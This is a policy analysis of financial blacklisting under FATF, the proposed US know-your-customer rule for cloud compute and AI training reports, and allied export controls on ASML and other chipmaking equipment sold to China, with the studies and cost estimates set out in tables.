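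### Measuring the damage

The political scientist Julia Morse calls this mechanism "unofficial market enforcement" in her book *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022). She argues that banks treat a listing as a credible sign of risk and move their money elsewhere. She found that industry groups and policymakers in the Philippines and Thailand pushed for reform because they feared the lists.

Her statistical test uses quarterly data on cross-border bank lending for 39 countries from 2010 to 2015, ten of which were listed at some point. It compares each country's lending while it was listed with its lending at other times, allowing for inflation, growth, debt and trends over time. Listing was associated with a fall in lending of about 15 percent. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, also concludes that listing significantly increased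 the number of states with laws against terrorist financing.

Other scholars reran the lending test in 2024 and got a different result. Morse's model dropped every country that lacked data on the control variables, which left 656 quarterly observations. When the scholars removed the controls and used 2,680 observations, the estimated fall in lending shrank to about 2 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. They also found no significant drop in foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. They suggest that banks consult many lists besides FATF's and buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients, so one more warning about a whole country adds little. On this view, governments comply because they believe listing will hurt them, whether or not it does.

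*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, looks at all kinds of capital inflow. Its main estimate covers 81 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, 28 of which FATF had listed. The effect of listing is hard to isolate because capital flows also depend on interest rates, commodity prices, exchange rates and much else. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 candidate control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression.

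They used lasso, a method that picks out the variables that matter. An ordinary regression chooses coefficients β to make its squared prediction errors as small as possible. Lasso adds a penalty for the size of the coefficients and minimises

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ′β)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

where y is the capital inflow, x the controls and λ the strength of the penalty. Variables that improve the prediction only slightly are not worth the penalty, so their coefficients fall to zero. Kida and Paetzold ran lasso once to find the controls that predict capital inflows, and again to find those that predict grey-listing. They then estimated the effect of listing in an ordinary regression with every control that either run had selected. This makes it less likely that they missed something that both causes a listing and drives capital away.

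Capital inflows were lower by 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP from three quarters before a listing was announced to three quarters after, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5 percent. Foreign direct investment was lower by 3.0 percent of quarterly GDP, and purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9 percent. The estimate for total inflows is 4.8 percent with one quarter on either side of the announcement and 8.2 percent with four. Listed quarters made up only about 0.7 percent of the data, but the estimate stayed between 6.3 and 7.5 percent when the researchers rebalanced the sample in three ways.

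In a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui found a smaller effect with related methods. They also compared flows just before and just after FATF published each decision, since other causes are unlikely to change on that date. Inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points of GDP at publication. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. After a country left the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflow returned, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

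The table compares these results with those of Collin, Cook and Soramaki (2016), who used records from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks.

| Study | What it measured | Change linked to listing |
|---|---|---|
| Collin, Cook and Soramaki | Number of payments received from abroad, 2004–2014 | down 7–10% |
| Morse | Cross-border bank lending, 2010–2015 | down about 15% |
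| Kida and Paetzold | All capital inflows, 2000–2017 | down 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking and capital inflows | down 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

Only the last two rows use comparable measures, and their estimates differ by a factor of three to six. Lagarda and Verastegui point out that results in this field vary with the sample and with how researchers define a listing. Listing probably reduces inflows for some countries, though by less than the early estimates suggested. Whatever the size of the effect, governments seem to have feared listing enough to pass laws.

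### Weak results and high costs

Countries have found it easier to pass the laws FATF calls for than to enforce them. FATF's 2022 *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* found that 76 percent of assessed countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that many still struggled to use them effectively. The gap is especially wide in poor countries. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that evaluators had rated 84 percent of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries as low in effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern, since states tend to keep the parts of an agreement that are easy to carry out.

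Rich countries have the same problem. In field experiments, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman approached banks around the world, posing as clients whose details should have aroused suspicion. They judged compliance to be quite low, and banks in the leading financial powers were among the least compliant.

Ronald Pol makes the broadest criticism of the rules in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020). He estimates that they affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover from criminals. He argues that banks, taxpayers and ordinary customers bear more of the burden than criminals do.

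Both of Pol's figures are rough, because nobody can measure criminal income well. Recovered money also leaves out the crimes that customer checks deter and those that bank records help the police solve. But deterrence is also hard to measure, so this objection doesn't show that the rules are worth their cost. The studies of capital flows don't show this either. Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results concern market pressure, not whether money laundering fell. FATF has partly accepted the criticism, since its current round of evaluations puts more weight on effectiveness.

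High costs also encourage banks to drop whole groups of customers rather than check them one by one, a practice known as de-risking. This can hurt exporters who are not suspected of anything, because many depend on letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the seller once the goods have shipped. Letters of credit need a working link between banks in the buyer's and seller's countries. Morse (2020) found that exports were on average 40.9 percent lower in the countries where banks were most likely to end such links. This figure compares types of country, so it does not measure the effect of a listing. In a related paper, *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, Morse argues that financial cooperation has damaged some of the most vulnerable economies.

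FATF has tried to limit this. It tells banks to judge clients by their individual risk, and in June 2026 it revised a recommendation to protect humanitarian aid from the side effects of sanctions. But it can only partly solve the problem, because its lists work by making banks wary. If banks stopped reacting to the grey list, governments would face much less pressure.

Poorer countries also complain that they live under rules they did not write. The nineteen jurisdictions on the grey list in early 2021 were mostly small or developing ones, including Burkina Faso, Cambodia, Jamaica and Yemen. The United States, by contrast, received FATF's lowest rating for the transparency of company ownership in its 2016 evaluation and never went on the list. FATF can answer that it has listed members too, including Türkiye and South Africa. In 2024 it changed its criteria to focus on members, high-income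 countries and those with large financial sectors. Least developed countries now face review for listing only if they pose a significant risk.

FATF went further in October 2026 by agreeing to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). Barbados, Namibia and Thailand also represented themselves for the first time, as guests. These steps give poorer countries some relief and a chance to be heard, but FATF's members still write the standards.

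### Crypto-asset firms

FATF extended its recommendations to crypto-assets in October 2018 and added detailed requirements in June 2019. Exchanges and similar firms must be licensed or registered and must check their customers. Under the "Travel Rule", they must also send identifying information about the sender and recipient with each transfer. Crypto firms resemble cloud providers more than banks do, because their industry is young, they serve customers anywhere over the internet, and they can easily move to a lenient country.

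FATF (2026) tracks adoption in a yearly update, which combines published evaluations with a survey of governments. The table shows how adoption has changed.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated jurisdictions rated largely or fully compliant | 26% | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Survey respondents that had passed a Travel Rule law | 39% | 69% | 73% | 83% |
| Survey respondents that ban crypto firms fully or partly | 11% | 14% | 20% | 23% |

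The Travel Rule figure overstates progress. It comes from governments' own answers to a 2026 survey, and 58 of the 205 jurisdictions did not reply. FATF assumes that those 58 have made no progress, so the 91 governments with a law are fewer than half of the network, although some of the others ban crypto firms outright. Around half of the 91 had not yet taken any action to enforce the rule. Only one of the 149 evaluated jurisdictions was fully compliant with the crypto standard, and only 59 had satisfactory licensing requirements.

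A ban lets a government appear strict with little effort. FATF permits bans, but warns that they achieve little if a government does not look for firms that operate anyway. Of the 21 jurisdictions with a full ban, 16 reported some supervisory or enforcement action against illegal operators. Offshore firms are even harder to control, because FATF's standard requires a country to cover only firms that are incorporated or located there. A firm can therefore register in one country and serve customers in another. About a third of the governments with licensing rules have gone beyond the standard and also require some offshore firms to get a licence.

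Criminals can launder large sums through these gaps. In the press release for the update, FATF (2026) cites a financial conglomerate based in Cambodia that laundered at least $4 billion between 2021 and 2025 for clients that included fraud gangs and North Korean hackers. According to the same release, about 97 percent of the world's crypto market is in a limited group of jurisdictions that FATF considers materially important. FATF now concentrates on that group, and in October 2026 it launched a targeted review of these jurisdictions, with results due in June and October 2027.

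### Which conditions hold for compute

Proposals to extend banks' know-your-customer checks to cloud services would need a similar way to put pressure on host states. The nearest equivalent to access to dollar payments is access to advanced AI chips, and a club like the one Heim and colleagues suggest could deny those chips to outsiders.

The threat of withholding chips weakens over time, however. A bank needs its correspondent bank for every payment, so losing the account hurts at once, whereas a data centre needs its chip supplier mainly when it buys, and the chips go on working for years. A host state that already has the chips it wants could drop the checks and suffer little until its hardware became outdated. Suppliers would have the most influence before delivery, or if they sold in small batches.

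Cloud providers also have no equivalent of correspondent banks. A bank in a listed country cannot easily pay anyone abroad without a foreign bank that answers to its own regulator. A cloud provider can reach foreign customers directly over the internet, without a foreign company having to vouch for it. The chip seller comes closest to the correspondent's role, but it has less reason to refuse customers. A correspondent often saves money by closing a small, risky account, whereas a chip company loses a large sale if it turns away a data centre. Governments would have to order chip companies to refuse, and Barrett's doubts about costly sanctions would apply again.

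Supervision is another weak point. When most countries adopted FATF's recommendations, they already had bank supervisors who could inspect a bank's books and withdraw its licence. Few have a comparable authority for data centres, and creating one could be slow. Many governments passed laws to regulate crypto firms within a few years but have yet to build the offices that enforce them.

A compute regime would have the advantage of covering fewer parties than FATF, which tries to cover 205 jurisdictions and millions of bank customers. It would have to cover only the states with large data centres and the few customers who train the largest models. FATF's new focus on the main crypto markets suggests that covering most of an industry can be a more practical aim than covering every country.

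FATF also had an easier time bringing in rival governments. Russia joined in 2003 and China in 2007. FATF suspended Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, but China remains a member. Both governments had their own reasons to want banks to know their customers, and the rules did not stop their banks from growing. Beijing would have no such interest in checks meant to keep Chinese companies from renting advanced chips.

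## The American proposal for customer checks in the cloud

American officials first considered bank-style customer checks for cloud providers as a way to catch hackers. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to propose rules that would require American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Hackers abroad were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could identify them.

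The department asked the public for advice in September 2021 and received 21 comments. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the plan to AI. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models and make sure that foreign resellers of their services checked customers too. The department combined the two orders in one draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), and took comments on it until 29 April 2024.

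Under the plan, foreign rivals could take customers who disliked the checks, so American providers were in the same position as the early members in the example of ten host states.

### What the draft required

Each American provider of basic cloud services (IaaS) would have needed a written programme for identifying customers. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have had to collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number. It would also have had to log the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. A corporate customer would have had to name its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercised substantial control over it or held at least 25 percent of it.

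The provider then had to verify these details well enough to form a reasonable belief about who the customer was, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Its programme had to set out when it would refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not verify the customer. Once a year it had to certify the programme to the department and report figures such as the number of foreign accounts it had not verified.

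The department let each firm choose how to verify customers. It also dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers after commenters called this too burdensome.

The proposal would have required foreign resellers, which buy capacity from an American provider and rent it out to others, to run equivalent checks. Because American law is hard to enforce against these companies, the department would have made their American suppliers answerable for them. A supplier that knew a reseller had failed to fix a problem would have had 30 days to end the relationship. This would have given American providers a role somewhat like that of correspondent banks.

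The proposal also gave providers 15 days to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber ...". The report had to include the customer's details, the estimated number of operations in the training run, its start and end dates, and the type of chip. It also had to describe how the customer protected the finished model from theft and list any relevant breaches in the previous four years. The department planned to specify in later notices which models were covered.

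A provider could avoid the identity checks, but not the AI reports, by running an approved programme to deter abuse. The programme had to define warning signs, watch for them and respond, and senior managers had to oversee it. When judging applications, the department would have considered whether the provider helped police investigations and shared threat data with others in the industry.

The draft let the department ban or restrict the cloud accounts of a particular foreigner, or of everyone in a country where many people used American cloud services for attacks. The second power resembles FATF's blacklist, although providers would have acted under orders rather than out of caution. Providers that broke the rules faced civil fines of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher. A wilful violation could bring up to 20 years in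 prison.

### Why researchers want providers to check

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for customer checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), a few months before the draft. They argued that a government can control rented compute more precisely than exported chips, because a provider can limit how much compute a customer gets and cut off access at any time, whereas a chip is out of reach once it has shipped. Their scheme would apply only above a compute threshold, which officials would revise as the technology changed. They also wanted the United States to bring other countries into the scheme.

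The later paper by Heim and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, explains what a provider can learn without reading a customer's data or code. To bill a customer, the provider needs to know how many chips the customer used and for how long. It can also see signals such as how hard the chips are working and how much traffic passes between them. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, which looks different from hosting websites.

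The billing records alone can rule out most customers. Biden's order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. On chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, that takes

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 28 million chip-hours.

A customer would need about 12,900 such chips running at full speed to finish in 90 days, and more in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A provider can therefore be sure that a customer who rented 500 chips for a month did not cross the threshold.

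The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting companies, told the department that providers have no way to know when customers are training AI models. This is too strong for very large runs, because a provider can tell from the customer's bill whether one was possible. The objection is stronger when a customer did rent enough chips, since the customer might have used them to simulate the weather or serve an existing model. Technical signals can help distinguish these uses, but a customer could try to disguise those signals to hide a training run. A provider also could not easily learn how a customer stores its models or whether thieves have broken in. The department expected a report to take 20 minutes on average, which seems optimistic given that the provider would have to ask the customer for much of the information.

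### Customers who might go elsewhere

Commenters warned in 2021, and again in 2024, that customers would move to foreign providers. BSA (2024), which represents large software companies including Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, objected that customers would have to wait for verification before using an American service, while foreign competitors could admit them at once. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected corporate customers to leave rather than disclose confidential details of their ownership. It also worried about people under repressive governments who use privacy services to avoid giving their names.

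The draft only partly dealt with this. One clause required providers to verify customers before opening an account, but another let them set terms for using an account while checks continued. The department also asked commenters whether customers should get early access. It could therefore easily grant BSA's request for early access.

The draft did not address foreign rivals of American providers. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that American providers' foreign subsidiaries would not count as American providers, because commenters thought covering them would exceed Trump's order. A subsidiary that resold its parent's services might still have counted as a foreign reseller. But one that rented out its own servers seems to have been outside the rule, so a customer could perhaps have avoided the checks by using a foreign subsidiary of the same company.

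Neither trade group estimated how many customers would leave. The risk probably depends on what the customer is renting. Anyone who wants a small server can choose among thousands of hosts around the world, so a few minutes' delay or a request for a passport could make them switch. There are far fewer alternatives for a customer who needs more than ten thousand advanced chips for three months.

### Privacy law

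BSA objected to the two-year retention period because stored identity records attract thieves and European allies expect companies to keep as little personal data as possible. It proposed a maximum of 90 days. That would reduce the harm from a breach but defeat much of the purpose of keeping the records, since investigators may not trace an attack to a server until months after the hackers abandoned it. FATF asks banks to keep customer records for at least five years.

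Some of the 2021 commenters had already raised the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The department replied that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions, without saying which ones. But the GDPR lets companies process personal data to meet a legal duty only if that duty comes from EU or member-state law. A provider collecting a French customer's details under an American rule would have needed some other ground, such as its legitimate interest in preventing abuse.

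BSA's strongest legal objection was to the AI reports and rested on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that generally bars cloud providers from giving customer records to the government without a court order or similar legal demand. Providers would mostly have kept the identity records until investigators requested them, but the AI reports would have sent customers' names to the government automatically. BSA wanted customers to report their own training runs instead. That might avoid the legal problem, but the government would then depend on what customers chose to disclose, without a provider to check their claims. Asking customers to consent to the reports when they sign up might be a better solution.

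### The cost for a small host and a large cloud

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the bureau did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low figure assumes 25 providers. The high one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although the bureau thought most of them resold no cloud services.

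The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought even 1,837 firms was too few, and pointed to an industry category for hosting and data processing with more than 17,000. At the high estimate's average of about $93,500 per firm, that many firms would pay $1.6 billion a year. The true number depends on how one reads the definition of a covered service, which required that customers be able to run software "that is not predefined". BSA took this to exclude ready-made applications such as online office software. The coalition feared that it could cover blogging sites and cloud folders for family photos. This fear had some basis, because the department itself had said that the definition included proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors. The Motion Picture Association had also argued for including web hosts and the companies that register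 domain names.

The department assumed that a firm would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking. Each check would take a manager 20 minutes and cost about $39. Updating the programme would cost from $4,872 for one simple revision to $39,624 for three complex ones. The table applies these costs to two hypothetical firms, a small host with 100 new foreign accounts a year and a very large cloud provider with a million.

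| | Small host | Very large cloud |
|---|---|---|
| New foreign accounts a year | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Identity checks | $3,894 | $38.9 million |
| Updates to the programme | $4,872 | $39,624 |
| Cost per new account | $88 | $39 |
| Cost per new account, with set-up at $1 million | $1,511 | $39 |

By the department's figures, the large cloud pays more than 4,000 times as much in total, but the small host pays over twice as much per customer. Still, the small host's total of $8,766 a year would not ruin many companies. The last row adds a coalition member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering and $1 million to build the system. Spread over ten years at the department's 7 percent rate, this adds about $142,000 a year. That would matter little to the large cloud, but it raises the small host's cost per customer to about $1,500, more than many such customers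 are likely to spend.

The dispute over small firms therefore depends mostly on the cost of setting up. The department allowed for two weeks of a manager's time to develop a programme, roughly $9,400, and included no engineers' time, although many hosts would have to rebuild their sign-up pages and connect them to an identity-checking service. The $1 million figure comes from one unnamed company, which had an interest in a high number. A host that bought a standard service could probably spend much less, so the real cost is likely to be between the two figures.

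The coalition also cited a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review, compared with the department's figure of $39. This comparison is weaker because banks' reviews usually look into a client's business and sources of money, while the draft required checks only of identity and ownership.

Both groups made a better point, that providers might have to check American customers as well as foreign ones. The department said that providers need not verify Americans, but it also required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American, and a provider can't know who is foreign until it has checked. If one new customer in five were foreign, a cautious provider that verified everyone would spend five times as much on checks as one that verified only the foreign customers.

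The proposal would have given some small firms relief by letting American companies that only resold another provider's service adopt that provider's programme, but small hosts with their own servers could not have done this. The department refused a blanket exemption for small companies, arguing that attackers would simply use them. This is the leakage argument applied within one country, and it is reasonable if the purpose is to stop hackers.

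### Answering for resellers

Under the draft, an American provider could break the law by continuing to deal with a foreign reseller that did not check its customers. BSA objected that providers cannot see into a reseller's business and so cannot judge whether it is making a good-faith effort to prevent abuse. The duty applied only when the provider received evidence of a failure, so it did not require constant surveillance, but the department did not say how much evidence was enough. A provider facing large fines might have dropped resellers on slight suspicion, as banks have done with clients in poor countries.

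The coalition added that resellers guard their customer lists and would not want to share them with a supplier that might then sell to the same customers directly. The coalition seems to have overstated this problem. The draft defines a provider's customer as whoever signs a contract with it, so a reseller's customers would give their details to the reseller. The supplier would receive a description of the checks and some statistics. It would learn customers' names only from the AI reports, which should have been rare.

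### Determined abusers

The coalition's most serious objection was that the checks would not work, because criminals can use stolen identities, break into honest customers' accounts or rent servers abroad. It cited a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), which advises the president. NSTAC concluded that such checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers and warned that they might even expand the market in stolen identities.

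The plan NSTAC assessed included national identification numbers, which the department later dropped. Dropping them removes some of the cost and privacy risk that worried NSTAC but makes the checks easier to fool, so the doubt about their effectiveness remains. The department had no strong evidence that the checks would work. It said it lacked the data to put a value on the rule's benefits, and relied on the argument that records would help investigators trace attackers. The experience of banks is also discouraging, because many accepted suspicious clients in field experiments by Findley and colleagues.

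False papers would be less useful to someone training a very large model. A training run of 28 million chip-hours would cost about $56 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A customer spending that much usually negotiates a contract with the provider's sales staff and pays from a bank that has done its own checks. A well-funded buyer could still set up a shell company, so the duty to identify beneficial owners matters more here than the duty to collect email addresses.

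Hosting companies prefer to detect abuse by monitoring customers' behaviour. They told the department that they compare each account's activity with its past use and employ specialists to look for abuse, and the coalition cited a 2021 filing by Microsoft that described similar methods. The exemption for firms with an abuse-deterrence programme was meant to reward this work. The coalition complained that even the exemption assumed that firms collected identity documents, because the draft included suspicious documents among the warning signs, but the draft offered these only as examples. Its other complaint was fairer, because the department set no deadline for deciding on an application and could withdraw an exemption at any time, so a firm could not be sure that a programme would be worth the money.

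Supervision would also have been thin. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated the cost to the government at $409,200, enough for about 4,000 hours of an official's time at the wage it quoted. The inputs it printed beside that figure multiply to about $1 million, but even that would pay for only about five people to review the programmes of possibly more than a thousand companies.

### Would a high threshold help?

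BSA suggested that the AI reports cover only foreign customers with access to a very large, defined amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ operations. This would answer many of the objections. A host with 1,000 chips of the kind described above would need more than three years to supply that much, even if it gave every chip to one customer, so small firms would have nothing to report. The reports would affect few people's privacy, and the customers they covered would be those with the fewest alternatives abroad.

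A customer could still stay below a reporting threshold by dividing its work between two providers, though the work might go more slowly if the two clusters had to train a single model together. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases, but it would also cover some of the firms and customers that the high one had spared. BSA conceded that its proposal would miss powerful smaller models and catch customers using many chips for other purposes. The department planned to define the covered models in later notices, which would have let it adjust the threshold quickly. The coalition argued that the plan was illegal because a definition that creates duties for companies must go through public comment first.

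A threshold also does nothing to help catch hackers, which was the purpose of the 2021 order, because they need few chips and a server that costs a few dollars a month can be enough for an attack. A rule to catch them has to cover many small customers and therefore many small providers, while oversight of large-scale AI training needs to cover only a handful of each. By combining the two, the department exposed the AI reports to all the objections to the wider rule. BSA asked for separate rules, which would probably have helped the supporters of AI oversight too.

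### Supporting the principle and opposing the duty

BSA said that know-your-customer requirements "can play an important role" if they focus on the most capable models. Microsoft's policy paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* had gone further in May 2023, calling on the operators of AI data centres to know their customers. Yet BSA, with Microsoft among its members, opposed most of the draft's requirements. It wanted to make customers responsible for the AI reports, shorten the retention period, end the yearly certifications and remove criminal penalties.

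These positions can be consistent. A provider may sincerely want the whole industry to check customers and still object to a rule that applies to it but not to its foreign competitors. BSA also urged the government to develop an international framework for reporting on advanced models, which is the remedy one would expect from the ten-state example. But a company gives up nothing by supporting the principle, and an international framework could take many years to develop.

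One way to judge the support is to ask how much would change if the government accepted every amendment. BSA's version would still have required identity checks on foreign customers of basic cloud services, but it would have exempted firms that met recognised standards, such as international cybersecurity certifications, without a formal application. The largest cloud providers already hold such certificates, so the rule might have changed little for them. Downs and colleagues would call that a shallow agreement. The coalition opposed the draft more directly, asking the department to withdraw it and promising to keep working on voluntary good practice.

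### Where the proposal stands

The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the AI reports and the duties for foreign resellers. The 2021 order, which Trump had signed himself, remained in force. A March 2026 government notice on govinfo lists it among the measures taken under a continuing national emergency over cyberattacks.

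That order required the department only to propose a rule, and it has done so. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, the AI policy archive run by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, still lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, and the department does not seem to have issued a final version. The department instead introduced its next customer checks through export controls. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a rule of November 2026 requires chip suppliers to ask whether the customers of foreign data centres have ties to arms-embargoed countries.

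## Chipmaking machines: the United States, the Netherlands and Japan

Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make most advanced chipmaking machines. Chipmakers have much less choice of supplier than cloud customers, who can avoid American identity checks by renting a server in any of dozens of other countries. Controlling the machines therefore takes the consent of only three governments, all of them allies. Even so, they have disagreed for years about what their companies may sell to China and who decides.

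### What the machines do and who makes them

A factory builds a chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer, repeating a few steps for each layer. Deposition machines add a thin film of material. Lithography machines project a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and etching machines then remove the material that the pattern leaves exposed.

Shorter wavelengths of light print finer patterns. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines are older and use longer wavelengths. The best of them, called immersion machines, use 193-nanometre light and sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. ASML makes most of these machines too, and its main rival in immersion is Japan's Nikon. In etching and deposition, the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research compete with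 Japan's Tokyo Electron.

A factory can still make advanced chips with DUV machines by exposing the finest layers several times. China's largest chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), makes Huawei's AI processors this way. The Hindustan Times cites an industry estimate that only about 40 percent of these chips work, compared with the usual 80 percent. At that rate, SMIC would have to process twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips, and each wafer would take longer.

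The machines also depend on their makers after delivery. The makers' engineers install, calibrate and repair them, and update their software. Servicing and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would produce fewer working chips within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A government that controls servicing therefore keeps some influence over machines after they are exported, unlike with finished chips.

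### From one blocked sale to three sets of controls

In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes how Chinese chipmakers then turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy. The ban on EUV sales to China has held ever since, and only one government had to act because no other company could supply the machines.

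The United States acted alone in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licences for machines essential to making advanced chips in China and restricted what American citizens and companies could do to support that production. BIS received 43 relevant comments on the rules and answered them a year later (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Many commenters warned that foreign suppliers would undercut the controls, and that foreign manufacturers would replace American parts to escape American law. One pointed out that no ally had placed similar limits on its own citizens.

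BIS replied that the danger was too urgent to wait, and that it expected the Wassenaar Arrangement to adopt the controls later. That was optimistic, since Russia could block the change. The Biden administration instead secured Dutch and Japanese cooperation through direct talks. In July 2023 Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and in September the Netherlands began to require them for the most advanced immersion DUV machines. Neither government named China as the target.

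The American rules were still stricter, and in October 2023 BIS extended them to some older Dutch machines. American export law usually covers a foreign-made product bound for China only if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. For one class of lithography machine, BIS cut the threshold to zero, so a single controlled American part could bring a machine under the rules. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) lists ASML's NXT:1980Di among the affected models.

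In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for these older machines, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington. The Netherlands accepted the restriction but regained the right to decide on individual sales. It also tried to persuade other EU members to adopt similar controls. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, which relays reporting by POLITICO, notes that this was difficult because the EU runs trade policy while national governments decide on export controls.

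### What ASML earns in China

Published figures for China's share of ASML's 2025 sales range from 29 to 33 percent, mainly because the lower figure is a share of all sales (€32.7 billion in ASML's accounts) and the higher one is a share of machine sales alone (€24.5 billion). The table lists the two kinds of share separately. Its shares come from the Hindustan Times for 2022, Caixin Global and Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* for 2024, and Zacks and Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, for 2025. The last column is the share of all sales multiplied by ASML's total sales.

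| Year | China's share of machine sales | China's share of all sales | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 15% | no figure | no figure |
| 2024 | 41% | 36% | €10.2 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | 29% | €9.5 billion |
| 2026 (expected) | no figure | about 20% | about €9 billion |

The 2026 row uses ASML's forecast of €44 billion to €45 billion in total sales, as given in aktiencheck.de's *Washington will Chinas Chipfabriken den Stecker ziehen* (2026). China's share of ASML's sales has fallen by almost half since 2024, but the value of those sales has fallen by only about an eighth, because chipmakers elsewhere are buying far more machines for factories to supply AI.

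The two shares for 2025 also suggest that ASML's servicing and upgrades in China were worth about €1.4 billion, since machines account for about €8.1 billion of the €9.5 billion. This is close to the usual estimate of $1 billion to $1.5 billion reported by IO+.

Chinese companies have bought machines ahead of the controls. China's share of ASML's sales reached 46 percent in the third quarter of 2023, just as the Dutch licence rule took effect, although part of the increase came from a backlog of older orders. The share rose again in 2025, from 27 percent in the second quarter to 42 percent in the third, according to the Taipei Times (2025). By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. China's two main memory-chip makers, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), have enough machines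 for three years of expansion.

A ban on new sales would therefore take years to fully affect these companies. A long public debate about a ban also gives them time to order more machines.

### Who gains when another country's firms withdraw

No American company makes a rival to ASML's lithography machines, so ASML did not take its Chinese sales from American companies. In etching and deposition, American companies do have foreign rivals. Suppose a Chinese chipmaker spends $100 million a year on etching machines, half with an American company and half with a Japanese one. If the United States alone bans the sales and the Japanese machines are good enough, the American company loses $50 million a year in sales, the Japanese company gains them, and the chipmaker loses little.

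Because the United States moved first, joining the ban would now cost Japan $100 million a year, instead of the $50 million it would have lost by acting at the same time. Taking over the sales that another country's ban gives up is called backfilling. It is the same displacement of business as in the ten-state example, but in a market with only a few sellers. These figures exaggerate the effect, because a Japanese company could not replace every American machine.

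Servicing is the clearest real example of the collective action problem. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American law bars Applied Materials, Lam Research and the inspection-machine maker KLA from servicing equipment in Chinese plants that make advanced chips. ASML and Tokyo Electron may still service equipment there, including machines they can no longer sell to those plants. So American companies bear the cost of the restriction, while Chinese factories keep much of their equipment running with Dutch and Japanese help.

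Chinese toolmakers are also competitors. The broker Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-machine sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. If Chinese companies supply the machines that a ban blocks, the allies lose the sales and gain less security. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that tighter limits would push China to develop its own machines faster. Sales to China also help pay for research, on which ASML spent €4.7 billion in 2025.

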